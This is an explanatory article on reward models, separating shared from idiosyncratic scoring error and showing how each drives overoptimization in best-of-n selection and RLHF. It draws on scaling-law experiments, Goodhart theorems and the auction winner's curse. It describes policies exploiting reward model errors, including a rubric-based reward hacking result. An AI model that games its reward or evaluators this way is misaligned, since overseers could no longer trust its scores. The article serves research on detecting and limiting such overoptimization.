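# Shared and idiosyncratic errors in reward models, and how each affects overoptimization

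## What reward model error is and how it can be shared

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to measure how good the answer is. AI developers use reward models because they can score many answers quickly, while people need time to check whether each one is helpful or accurate. The score approximates human judgement with some error, so a search for high-scoring answers finds both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. *Overoptimization* means pushing the score up until true quality stops improving or gets worse.

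A reward model might score every answer to a question half a point too high, or it might score one answer half a point too high and the rest correctly. These two errors may do very different damage when people use the scores to choose answers or train a model.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Most reward models begin as language models. In the usual construction, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers add a small layer that converts the language model's final internal state into a single number, then train the result on comparisons. Each comparison consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method became standard around the release of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for this step. Labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking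 of nine yields 36 comparisons. Developers can also skip this training and prompt an ordinary language model to grade answers. Such a model is usually called a judge.

The score has two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers to a prompt, called candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. In reinforcement learning, the score is used to train the language model, which is called the *policy*. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions over answers. Training recipes have grown much longer since InstructGPT, and exact checks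 now supply the reward for many reasoning problems. Preference scores are still used, and the last stage of DeepSeek's R1 recipe combines them with exact checks.

### Three parts of a score

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the scores of several judges into parts. For a single reward model, a prompt x and a candidate a, their formula becomes

s(x,a) = q(x,a) + b(x) + e(x,a)

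Here q is the true quality that the score should measure. The shared error b is the mean error over the candidates for a prompt, so it depends only on the prompt and is the same for every candidate for that prompt. The idiosyncratic error e is the difference between a candidate's error and that mean, so it averages zero over the candidates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and printed the winning answers as n grew. A small reward model picked each winner, and a much larger reward model, standing in for true quality, also scored it. The table gives both scores and the difference between them for the winners at n = 3, 10, 30 and 100, with figures rounded after subtraction.

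| Answer, in brief | Score s | True quality q | Shared error b | Idiosyncratic error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.46 | −0.41 |
| A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.71 |
| Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Of these four answers, the tornado answer has the highest score but the lowest quality. Its score exceeds its quality by 1.23, a gap called *overstatement*. The sponge answer's quality is 0.82 higher than the tornado answer's, and that loss is the *regret*. The 0.46 calls for some caution for two reasons. Each answer had already beaten other answers on the small model's score, so the four aren't a representative sample of what the policy writes, and the subtraction assumes that both reward models use the same scale.

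When a judge gives the same score to candidates of different quality, its error differs between them, even though the identical scores look like a shared error. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes four candidates with qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge that ties them all at the top. The choice is then random, with an expected quality of about 0.74. The best candidate has an e of about −0.16, and the others have values between +0.04 and +0.06.

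The split also depends on the set of candidates. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers by 0.3 and makes no other mistake. If half the candidates are long, b is 0.15, and e is 0.15 for the long answers and −0.15 for the others. If all the candidates are long, b is 0.3 and e is zero, even though the reward model has not changed.

The scores alone do not determine q either. Afrin and Shihab prove that moving any quantity that averages zero over the candidates from e to q leaves every score unchanged. Researchers therefore need an outside measure of quality, such as human labels, an exact check of the answer, or a stronger reward model like the one used for the table.

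### What training on pairs leaves open

Comparisons train a reward model through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer a₁ to answer a₂ as

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = σ(s(x,a₁) − s(x,a₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

(The e in σ is the base of natural logarithms, not an error.) A gap of zero between the scores means even odds, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(s(x,a_w) − s(x,a_l)), averaged over all pairs, where a_w is the preferred answer and a_l the rejected one. Each step therefore pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's. Put the three parts of the score into that difference and it becomes

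s(x,a_w) − s(x,a_l) = [q(x,a_w) − q(x,a_l)] + [e(x,a_w) − e(x,a_l)]

Both answers belong to the same prompt, so b(x) cancels. If a labeler prefers the sponge to the tornado, the loss on that pair is 1.08, and adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. The comparisons don't push b(x) up or down, so its value depends on the network's starting weights and on how the network generalises from other prompts.

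Statisticians knew of this gap well before language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. It shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The second result applies to the exact optimum, which real training runs only approximate from limited samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, draws the practical lesson that a raw score is not an absolute measure of usefulness. One could object to calling b(x) an error in a reward model trained only on pairs, because the training data doesn't determine a correct value for it.

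Developers set the offset when they need to. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, shifted the scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero before reinforcement learning began. They applied the same shift to every prompt, so the differences between prompts remained. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero. They did this because they wanted to combine several reward models, and a median or minimum across models is not meaningful if each has its own offset for the prompt.

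Training leaves an offset unpenalised only when the reward model learns from comparisons. Training on answers labelled individually, for example as "toxic" or "correct", does penalise an offset, but it may not remove the offset for every prompt.

### Two meanings of "shared"

Researchers also call an error shared when several reward models make the same mistake. This is different from an error being the same for every candidate, and an error can be shared in either sense, both, or neither.

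| | Equal for all candidates to a prompt | Different between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| **In one reward model** | One model scores every answer too high | One model overrates an off-topic answer |
| **In several reward models** | All the models score every answer too high | All the models overrate the same wordy answer |

The right-hand column is based on real cases. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic reply that one reward model scored positively, an error that combining models can reduce. They also show a long-winded reply that failed to answer the question but got a positive score from every model in the group. The term *cross-judge error* distinguishes mistakes common to several models from the shared error b(x).

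Every judge overrates the wordy reply, so the error is shared across judges. But they do not overrate the other candidates by the same amount, so the error belongs to e. Afrin and Shihab state that an error of this kind can change which candidate wins, whereas a constant added to every candidate's score for a prompt cannot. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) makes the same distinction for leaderboards on which one panel of judges scores every entry. Averaging over the panel does not remove a bias that all its members share, but that bias can change the winner only if it favours particular entries. Afrin and Shihab use "idiosyncratic" for errors peculiar to one judge, so the overrated wordy reply is a common error in their terms but an idiosyncratic one when the comparison is between candidates.

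### The gold-model experiment

By 2022 researchers had often seen a reward model's score diverge from actual quality under optimization, but few had measured this carefully because human labels were too expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the expense by using a reward model in place of human labelers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called it the "gold" model, and treated its score as the truth. A policy generated 100,000 pairs of answers, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

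They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n it follows from n alone, as log n − (n−1)/n. A thousand candidates come to about 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and 60,000 candidates to only about 10. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

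Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how steeply quality climbs at first, and β sets how soon the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. At d = α/β, the selected answers are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

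The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, and they doubt that it holds there. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so KL is not a suitable measure for comparing the two methods. OpenAI reported elsewhere that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

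Ordinary noise does not explain the fall. If a score is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, quality accounts for Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) of any gain in score from selection. Quality therefore keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better from data where that is true, then apply the rule at lengths where it fails. This explanation is an interpretation, because the experiment did not isolate the cause. The gold model is also a reward model, and its errors may resemble the proxies', so the experiment does not measure any gap between gold score and human intent.

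The basic finding has held up in later work. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the data, so going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would about double it. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which trained new reward models as the policy changed, overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Overoptimization also occurs with newer kinds of reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges rated a trained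 model above its starting version when they applied a checklist of criteria, but judges of the same class preferred the starting version when they compared whole answers.

None of these results separates shared error, b(x), from idiosyncratic error, e(x,a). Gao and colleagues recentred each reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, but this removes only the average offset over all prompts and leaves the differences between prompts. It therefore remains unclear whether idiosyncratic error alone is responsible when the score keeps rising but quality does not. Shared error does not affect the choice between candidates for one prompt, but it might still do harm in reinforcement learning, where a single set of weights learns from many prompts.

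## Why choosing the best of several answers ignores shared error

Best-of-n sampling compares scores only among answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scores all of them half a point too high, their order doesn't change, and the system returns the same answer it would have without the error. Shared error therefore cannot cause overoptimization in best-of-n, and any fall in true quality as n grows comes entirely from idiosyncratic error. Often, though, idiosyncratic error only makes true quality rise less than the scores do.

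### The cancellation proof

Take one prompt x with n candidates, and suppose candidate k has the highest score, so that s_k ≥ s_j for every other candidate j. Now add b(x) to every score. The gap between k and any rival is

(s_k + b(x)) − (s_j + b(x)) = s_k − s_j ≥ 0

Adding the shared error b(x) to every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate wins or break any ties. If candidate k wins, the regret is the highest quality in the set minus q_k, so it doesn't change either. The winning score overstates the candidate's quality by b(x) + e_k, where e_k is the idiosyncratic error, so adding the shared error changes the overstatement by exactly b(x).

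In the earlier riddle example, subtracting the shared error of 0.46 from all four scores leaves the tornado answer in first place, with 0.44 against 0.19 for the runner-up. The regret is still 0.82, and only the overstatement changes, falling from 1.23 to 0.77.

This proof needs no assumption about how errors are distributed, and it holds for a shared error of any size. Landesberg reaches the same conclusion by splitting scores into a prompt mean and deviations from it, and noting that selection depends only on the deviations. The result also covers a system that keeps the top five candidates, and one that samples candidates with probability proportional to e^(score), where the common factor e^(b(x)) cancels.

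Shared error does matter when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold. If a chatbot returns an answer only when its score exceeds 0.8, a shared error can decide whether the user gets an answer. Arbuzov computed a similar case, with 100 candidates for 10 places and a pool whose average drifted unnoticed. Taking the top ten captured 0.96 of the quality that a perfect judge would have captured, whatever the drift. A threshold set in advance captured only 0.64 to 0.85, mostly because places went unfilled. Shared error also matters when a developer ranks answers to different prompts against each other, for example to keep the highest-scoring tenth of a dataset.

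A scale with a ceiling can turn a shared error into an idiosyncratic one. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100 and adds ten points to each score, up to the maximum. Two answers that deserve 97 and 92 both get 100. The errors are then 3 and 8, and the scores no longer show which answer is better.

### How much idiosyncratic error costs

Calculating the loss requires stronger assumptions. Suppose the quality of the policy's answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ_q², and the idiosyncratic errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ_e². Suppose also that each error is independent of the qualities and of the other errors. Because b(x) is the mean error over every answer the policy might write, the idiosyncratic errors in one set of n candidates need not sum to zero.

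Each score is then normal with mean μ + b(x) and variance σ_q² + σ_e². Write m_n for the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's expected score is

μ + b(x) + √(σ_q² + σ_e²) · m_n

Only part of that rise is real. For normal variables, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

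μ + [σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)] · (s − b(x) − μ)

Best-of-n looks only at scores, so this formula applies to the winner too. Putting in the winner's expected score gives the gain in quality over a random answer, and the rest of the rise is error:

True gain = σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²) · m_n

Overstatement from selection = σ_e² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²) · m_n

The total overstatement for the prompt is the second quantity plus b(x). Arbuzov gives the same result in different notation and identifies it as a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

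Suppose there are 16 candidates, with a quality variance of 1 and a total error variance of 4. If three of the four units of error variance are shared, then σ_e² is 1 and the true gain is 1.77/√2, or about 1.25. If all four are idiosyncratic, then σ_e² is 4 and the gain is 1.77/√5, or about 0.79. The table includes two more splits of the same total.

| Shared variance | Idiosyncratic variance | True gain | Regret | Overstatement from selection |
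|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |

If all the error were idiosyncratic, a developer would need more than 200 candidates to get the gain of 1.25 that 16 candidates give in the third row. In the last row, the reward model's scores are just as inaccurate on average, but the highest-scoring answer is always the best one.

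Shared error still affects how accurately the score reflects the chosen answer's quality. With a shared variance of 3, b(x) typically shifts a prompt's score up or down by about 1.7 points, which is more than selection adds in the third row. If b(x) averages zero over prompts, these shifts cancel in the average over a large test set, but the overstatement from selection remains.

The same result can be written with a correlation. Let each candidate's total error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two candidates for the same prompt have correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. The shared variance is then ρσ² and the idiosyncratic variance is (1 − ρ)σ², so

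True gain = σ_q² / √(σ_q² + (1 − ρ)σ²) · m_n

Overstatement from selection = (1 − ρ)σ² / √(σ_q² + (1 − ρ)σ²) · m_n

The rows of the table correspond to ρ = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Correlation between the candidates' errors helps selection, but correlation between judges' errors limits how much averaging over several judges can reduce error.

A single ρ is a simplification because real candidates often come in clusters. For example, five of 16 answers might contain the same wrong step, which the reward model overrates. Those five share an error, but it raises their scores relative to the other eleven, so it counts as idiosyncratic and can change which answer is chosen.

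### Why quality never falls in this model

The true gain is a fixed multiple of m_n, so when errors are independent and normal, quality keeps rising with n, however slowly. Even in the first row of the table, quality rises by a fifth as much as the score.

Gao and colleagues fitted the curve d(α − βd) to their best-of-n results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The normal model predicts an almost straight line, with β near zero, because m_n stays close to 1.3 times d between n = 16 and n = 1,000. However, the measured curve bends down. They concluded that either the noise violates the model's assumptions or some other mechanism is at work.

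True quality also falls in experiments that measure it with an exact check. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model and let a reward model choose. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Shared error could not have contributed to either drop, by the cancellation proof.

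The normal model's failure here must come from its assumption that error is normal or its assumption that error is independent of quality. Its assumption that quality is normal is also wrong, since these answers are either right or wrong, but that doesn't explain the failure. Suppose right answers have quality 1, wrong answers have quality 0, and error is still normal and independent of quality. The odds that an answer with score s is right are then the policy's ordinary odds multiplied by exp[(s − b(x) − ½)/σ_e²]. These odds increase with s, so accuracy would still rise with n.

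### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Extreme values are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved how heavy tails affect selection. They considered all answers that score above a threshold t and let t rise, which is similar to letting n rise in best-of-n.

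An answer of quality v clears the threshold t if its error exceeds t − v, so a better answer can clear it with a smaller error. If the error is normal with standard deviation 2 and the threshold is 10, an answer of quality 1 is about 12 times as likely to clear it as an answer of quality 0. At a threshold of 100, the ratio is in the tens of billions, so stricter selection increasingly favours quality.

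If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, the ratio is 1.37 at a threshold of 10 and 1.03 at 100, so good answers have almost no advantage at the higher threshold. Nearly every answer that clears it does so because of one very large error, and good and bad answers are equally likely to have such errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove that in this situation the expected quality of the selected answers returns to the policy's ordinary average. The proof assumes independent error, with a tail somewhat heavier than the basic definition requires, and quality with a sufficiently lighter tail. If moderate selection improves quality, stricter selection must eventually erase the improvement, leaving quality at the average rather than below it. If the error's tail is instead light enough and quality has no upper limit, they prove that expected quality grows without bound.

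A KL penalty may not help in training when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Some policies can then get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, even though their answers are no better than that model's.

A high correlation between score and quality does not rule out heavy-tailed error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the correlation for independent error as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the error variance divided by the quality variance. A ratio of 0.01 gives a correlation of 0.995, but the variance gives little information about the one-in-a-million error that gets an answer chosen from a very large set.

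Strictly speaking, no real reward model has heavy-tailed error, because a language model with a limited context can receive only finitely many inputs and its scores therefore have a maximum. The theorem is still relevant if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range that selection reaches. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed.

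### Error that rises as quality drops

Quality can also fall when error depends on quality. The simplest version keeps the normal distributions and lets quality and error have a covariance c, which is negative when worse answers tend to get larger errors. From a formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, it follows that

True gain = (σ_q² + c) / √(σ_q² + σ_e² + 2c) · m_n

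The gain is negative when c is below −σ_q². Each one-point drop in quality then comes with an average rise in error of more than one point, so worse answers get higher scores on average. This can happen only if error varies more than quality does. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more, and their result that quality keeps growing depends on this assumption.

If quality has a variance of 1, idiosyncratic error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is on average 0.62 worse than a random answer, though its score is 2.50 higher. In this example, the selected answer's average quality falls with every candidate added, starting with the second. Selecting with a real reward model usually improves quality at first and reduces it later, as more candidates are added, so the relation between error and quality must change at higher scores.

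A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues behaves this way without heavy tails. Quality has a standard normal distribution. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean zero and variance 4, and all other answers get no error. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, yet mean quality is about 0.74 for answers scoring above 1 and about 0.34 for those scoring above 3. The mean falls because middling answers with large positive errors increasingly outnumber the really good answers as scores rise.

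Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very high thresholds as 0, but it is 1, because the better answers within the middling group still need less error in their favor to reach the threshold. Their argument still holds with this correction, and quality stays bounded even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero. A reward model that is merely less reliable on some kinds of answer can therefore lose much of its gain, and the loss will be greater if those answers are also poor.

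When errors depend on quality and have heavy tails, selecting for high scores can lower quality below the baseline. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which quality is never negative and averages 1, and low-quality answers are more likely to get huge errors. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², the mean quality of answers scoring above a high threshold t is about 1/t². At a threshold of 10 that is 0.01, close to the worst possible. With a somewhat lighter tail, 1/x³, it is about 0.001. Lighter tails do more harm in this case because an extreme error then requires an even worse answer.

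Kwa and colleagues think that dependence explains the falls that Gao and colleagues measured, since the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They did not test this explanation, and they mention that better searches might find heavy tails. The cancellation proof applies to every reward model, but the other results only show what would follow if errors had a certain shape. Only measurement can show how much of a real model's error is shared, how the tails of that error behave, and whether the error grows on worse answers.

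### Judging a reward model by its average error

A natural test of a reward model is to average the squared differences between its scores and true quality. For the candidates to one prompt, that average is b(x)² plus the mean of e². Only the second term can affect which candidate is chosen. Every row of the table above has a mean squared error of 4, but the regret ranges from 0 to 0.98.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, compare squared error with *pairwise error*, the rate at which the reward model and true quality disagree about which of two answers to a prompt is better. A tie on only one side counts as half a disagreement. They prove that pairwise error can be zero while squared error is arbitrarily large, using scores equal to the true quality multiplied by a constant. For example, if three answers have qualities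 1, 2 and 3 and scores 10, 20 and 30, the order is perfect but the mean squared error is 378. Scores that add 100 to every quality also give zero pairwise error, with a mean squared error of 10,000. In both cases, best-of-n always picks the best answer.

They also prove a converse. A few answers could be excellent and the rest nearly equal in quality, with a coin flip raising or lowering each score by a small amount. The squared error can then be arbitrarily small, yet the reward model misorders a substantial share of pairs, at least a fifth if one answer in ten is excellent. These mistakes do little harm because the misordered answers are almost equally good.

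A large squared error does not show that best-of-n chooses badly. A small one is more reassuring, since earlier work uses it to bound the loss in expected quality, as Sriraman and Block note. A better test compares answers to the same prompt, or subtracts the prompt's average from both scores and qualities before measuring the error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) takes the first approach and derives a relationship between pairwise accuracy and regret under the normal model. In the worked example, the reward model orders 65% of same-prompt pairs correctly when all its error is idiosyncratic, 75% when three-quarters is shared, and 100% when all of it is shared.

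Pairwise error can also mislead, because it averages over typical answers while best-of-n selects unusual ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains a phrase that the reward model scores above everything else, and the model ranks all other answers correctly. Its pairwise error is only about 0.2%, but best-of-n picks a worthless answer whenever the candidates include one. That happens in 1.6% of sets of 16 candidates and 63% of sets of 1,000.

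A bound from Sriraman and Block describes this risk in general. They measure performance by win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the policy. Compared with any target policy, best-of-n loses at most an amount of the order of

n · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term for good answers that n samples may miss)

where ε is the pairwise error. The missing-answers term shrinks as n grows. The other term grows, because best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as common as it is in the policy's ordinary output. Choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the candidates, instead of taking the single highest, gives a bound that doesn't worsen with n. Neither bound carries over to average quality. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the pairwise error is tiny and the loss in average quality is as large as one likes, because a count of misordered pairs ignores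 how much better one answer is than the other.

The size of the gaps between scores also matters in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Best-of-n would work perfectly with such a model because it uses only the order of the scores.

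## What auction theory explains and which corrections it offers

The highest of several noisy scores usually overstates the quality of its answer, even when the reward model is right on average. Oil companies had the same problem when they estimated the value of drilling rights, and economists have studied it since the 1970s as the winner's curse. Their work explains why winning is evidence that an estimate is too high. It also suggests remedies, some of which only bring the winner's score closer to its true quality, while others can change which answer wins.

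### Why winning is evidence of error

In a private-value auction, each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the others. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much, and each bidder has a different estimate. Auctions of drilling rights are close to common-value, because the amount of oil under a tract doesn't depend on who drills for it. Kagel and Levin note in their survey of experiments, *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2001), that most real auctions mix the two. For example, someone bidding for a painting may want both to enjoy it and to resell it later.

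The winner's curse comes from common-value auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971. Suppose each company estimates a tract's value, and the estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, and that estimate is probably too high. Companies therefore tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this claim with a mathematical model under more general conditions.

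The size of the error is easy to calculate in the setting Kagel and Levin use for their experiments. An item has value v, and each of n bidders receives a private estimate x that is equally likely to fall anywhere between v − w and v + w. A bidder who knows only x should expect the item to be worth x, unless x is near the ends of the range of possible values.

Now suppose the bidder with the highest estimate wins. The highest of n random points in an interval lies, on average, n/(n+1) of the way up. The winner's estimate therefore averages

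v − w + 2w · n/(n+1) = v + w(n−1)/(n+1)

and the expected value of the item to a winner with estimate x is

E[v | x is the highest of n] = x − w(n−1)/(n+1)

If w is $30, an estimate of $100 implies an expected value of $82 for a bidder who has beaten three rivals, and $77.50 for one who has beaten six. Bidders have to subtract this difference before they bid, because a bid only matters if it wins.

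In theory, bidders should bid lower still, because deducting only w(n−1)/(n+1) lets them break even on average. In equilibrium, they deduct about 2w/(n+1) more to make a profit. This second deduction has no counterpart in best-of-n sampling, where nobody pays a price for the winning sample.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two outcomes that go by that name. The winner may pay more than the item is worth and lose money, or may make a smaller profit than estimated. The second outcome corresponds to overstatement in a reward model.

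### Matching auctions to reward models

In a "common value" auction, the bidders share a true value, but in the calculation above their errors are independent. To add a shared error, suppose that every company relies on the same seismic survey, which makes the tract look $5 million too valuable. If each company's bid rises by the full $5 million, the same company wins and overpays by an extra $5 million. The deduction for winning doesn't remove this extra loss, because the survey would have inflated the winning bid whoever won. Comparing the bids doesn't expose the survey's error either, because it raises them all equally.

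The faulty survey is like b(x), the shared error in a reward model, but only if it raises all bids by the same amount. If some companies trust the survey more than others, the mistake affects their bids unequally and can decide who wins.

An auction also differs from best-of-n because it has many bidders estimating one item, while best-of-n has one reward model scoring many answers. Smith and Winkler named the second problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Arbuzov treats both as cases of taking the maximum of noisy judgments, and the overstatement follows the same mathematics. But in a pure common-value auction the item is worth the same to everyone, so total value doesn't depend on who wins, and errors do harm only through the price. In best-of-n the answers differ in quality, so an error can also make the system choose a worse answer and cause regret. A system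 that has several judges score one answer and keeps the highest score would be a closer match to the auction.

Auctions and best-of-n also differ in what the losing estimates reveal. Rival bidders are estimating the same value, so a bidder who learns that all the others came in lower has reason to lower their own estimate. In best-of-n, if the developer knows how quality and error are distributed, and both are independent across answers, the winner's expected quality depends only on its own score, not on the losing scores. More candidates still lead to a larger overstatement, because they produce higher winning scores.

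Smith and Winkler's example shows that overstatement and regret can move in opposite directions. It has three options, whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. These rows come from the correction in Smith and Winkler (2007), because the paper's original figures came from a faulty simulation.

| Gap in true value between neighbouring options | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best option |
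|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Overstatement is largest in the first row, but regret is zero there because all three options are equally good. In the second row, overstatement is smaller, but a wrong choice produces a regret of at least 1, so average regret is at least 0.27.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on picking the best treatment in a randomized experiment, treats the two quantities as separate definitions of the winner's curse. It points out that regret is zero if and only if the best option is chosen. A more accurate estimate of the chosen option's value affects regret only if it changes the choice.

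### Whether bidders correct for it

Records of oil auctions suggest that winners overpaid, but a wide spread of bids doesn't prove it. Thaler reports that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 26% of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. Capen later told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that the bids had followed a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

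The profits are disputed too. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that 1,223 leases issued in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969 lost an average of about $192,000 each at a 12.5% discount rate. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with different assumptions about prices and interest, and found that the companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 firms they examined would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. In the early sales, tracts with seven or more bidders lost money on average. Those losses fit the winner's curse, but they would also occur if firms corrected properly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more than that.

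Economists turned to experiments, where they could know the true value. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions with business students at Boston University, selling jars of coins or paper clips worth $8.00 each. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, for an average loss of $2.01. The results reflect both shared and idiosyncratic errors. The average estimate was $2.87 too low, which should have protected the winners, yet the average winning bid was $4.88 above that estimate. A few very high bids strongly affected the averages, and the students got no feedback between auctions.

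Kagel and Levin addressed both weaknesses in their experiments. They used the setting with private estimates described above, gave bidders starting money, and showed them all the bids and the true value after each auction. In the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57, while the equilibrium model predicted a profit of $1.90. Winning bids exceeded the item's expected value given a win 82% of the time, and 40% of the bidders went bankrupt.

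The bidders in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) had already taken part in at least one experiment of this kind. In groups of three or four, they made $4.32 per auction, compared with a predicted $7.48. In groups of six or seven, they lost $0.54, compared with a predicted profit of $4.82. They should have bid more cautiously when they faced more rivals, but they bid more aggressively.

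Hansen and Lott objected that bidders with little money to lose may have had good reason to gamble. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their bidders had enough cash that overbidding didn't pay. The incentive to gamble would also have been stronger in small groups, yet small groups bid more carefully. Lind and Plott found much the same results in auctions that almost eliminated bankruptcy. In similar experiments, managers from construction firms did about as badly as students, despite their professional experience.

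Language models are also subject to the winner's curse. Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and the small reasoning model GPT-5-mini, in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026). As with people, the curse was worse for all five when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest bid. But most of the models that departed from the theory in second-price auctions bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and bidding is a different task from scoring answers.

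A developer who assumes the winning score is accurate makes the same mistake as the bidders, and the overestimate grows with n in the same way. Unlike an oil company, though, the developer knows n exactly.

### Deducting the same amount from every score

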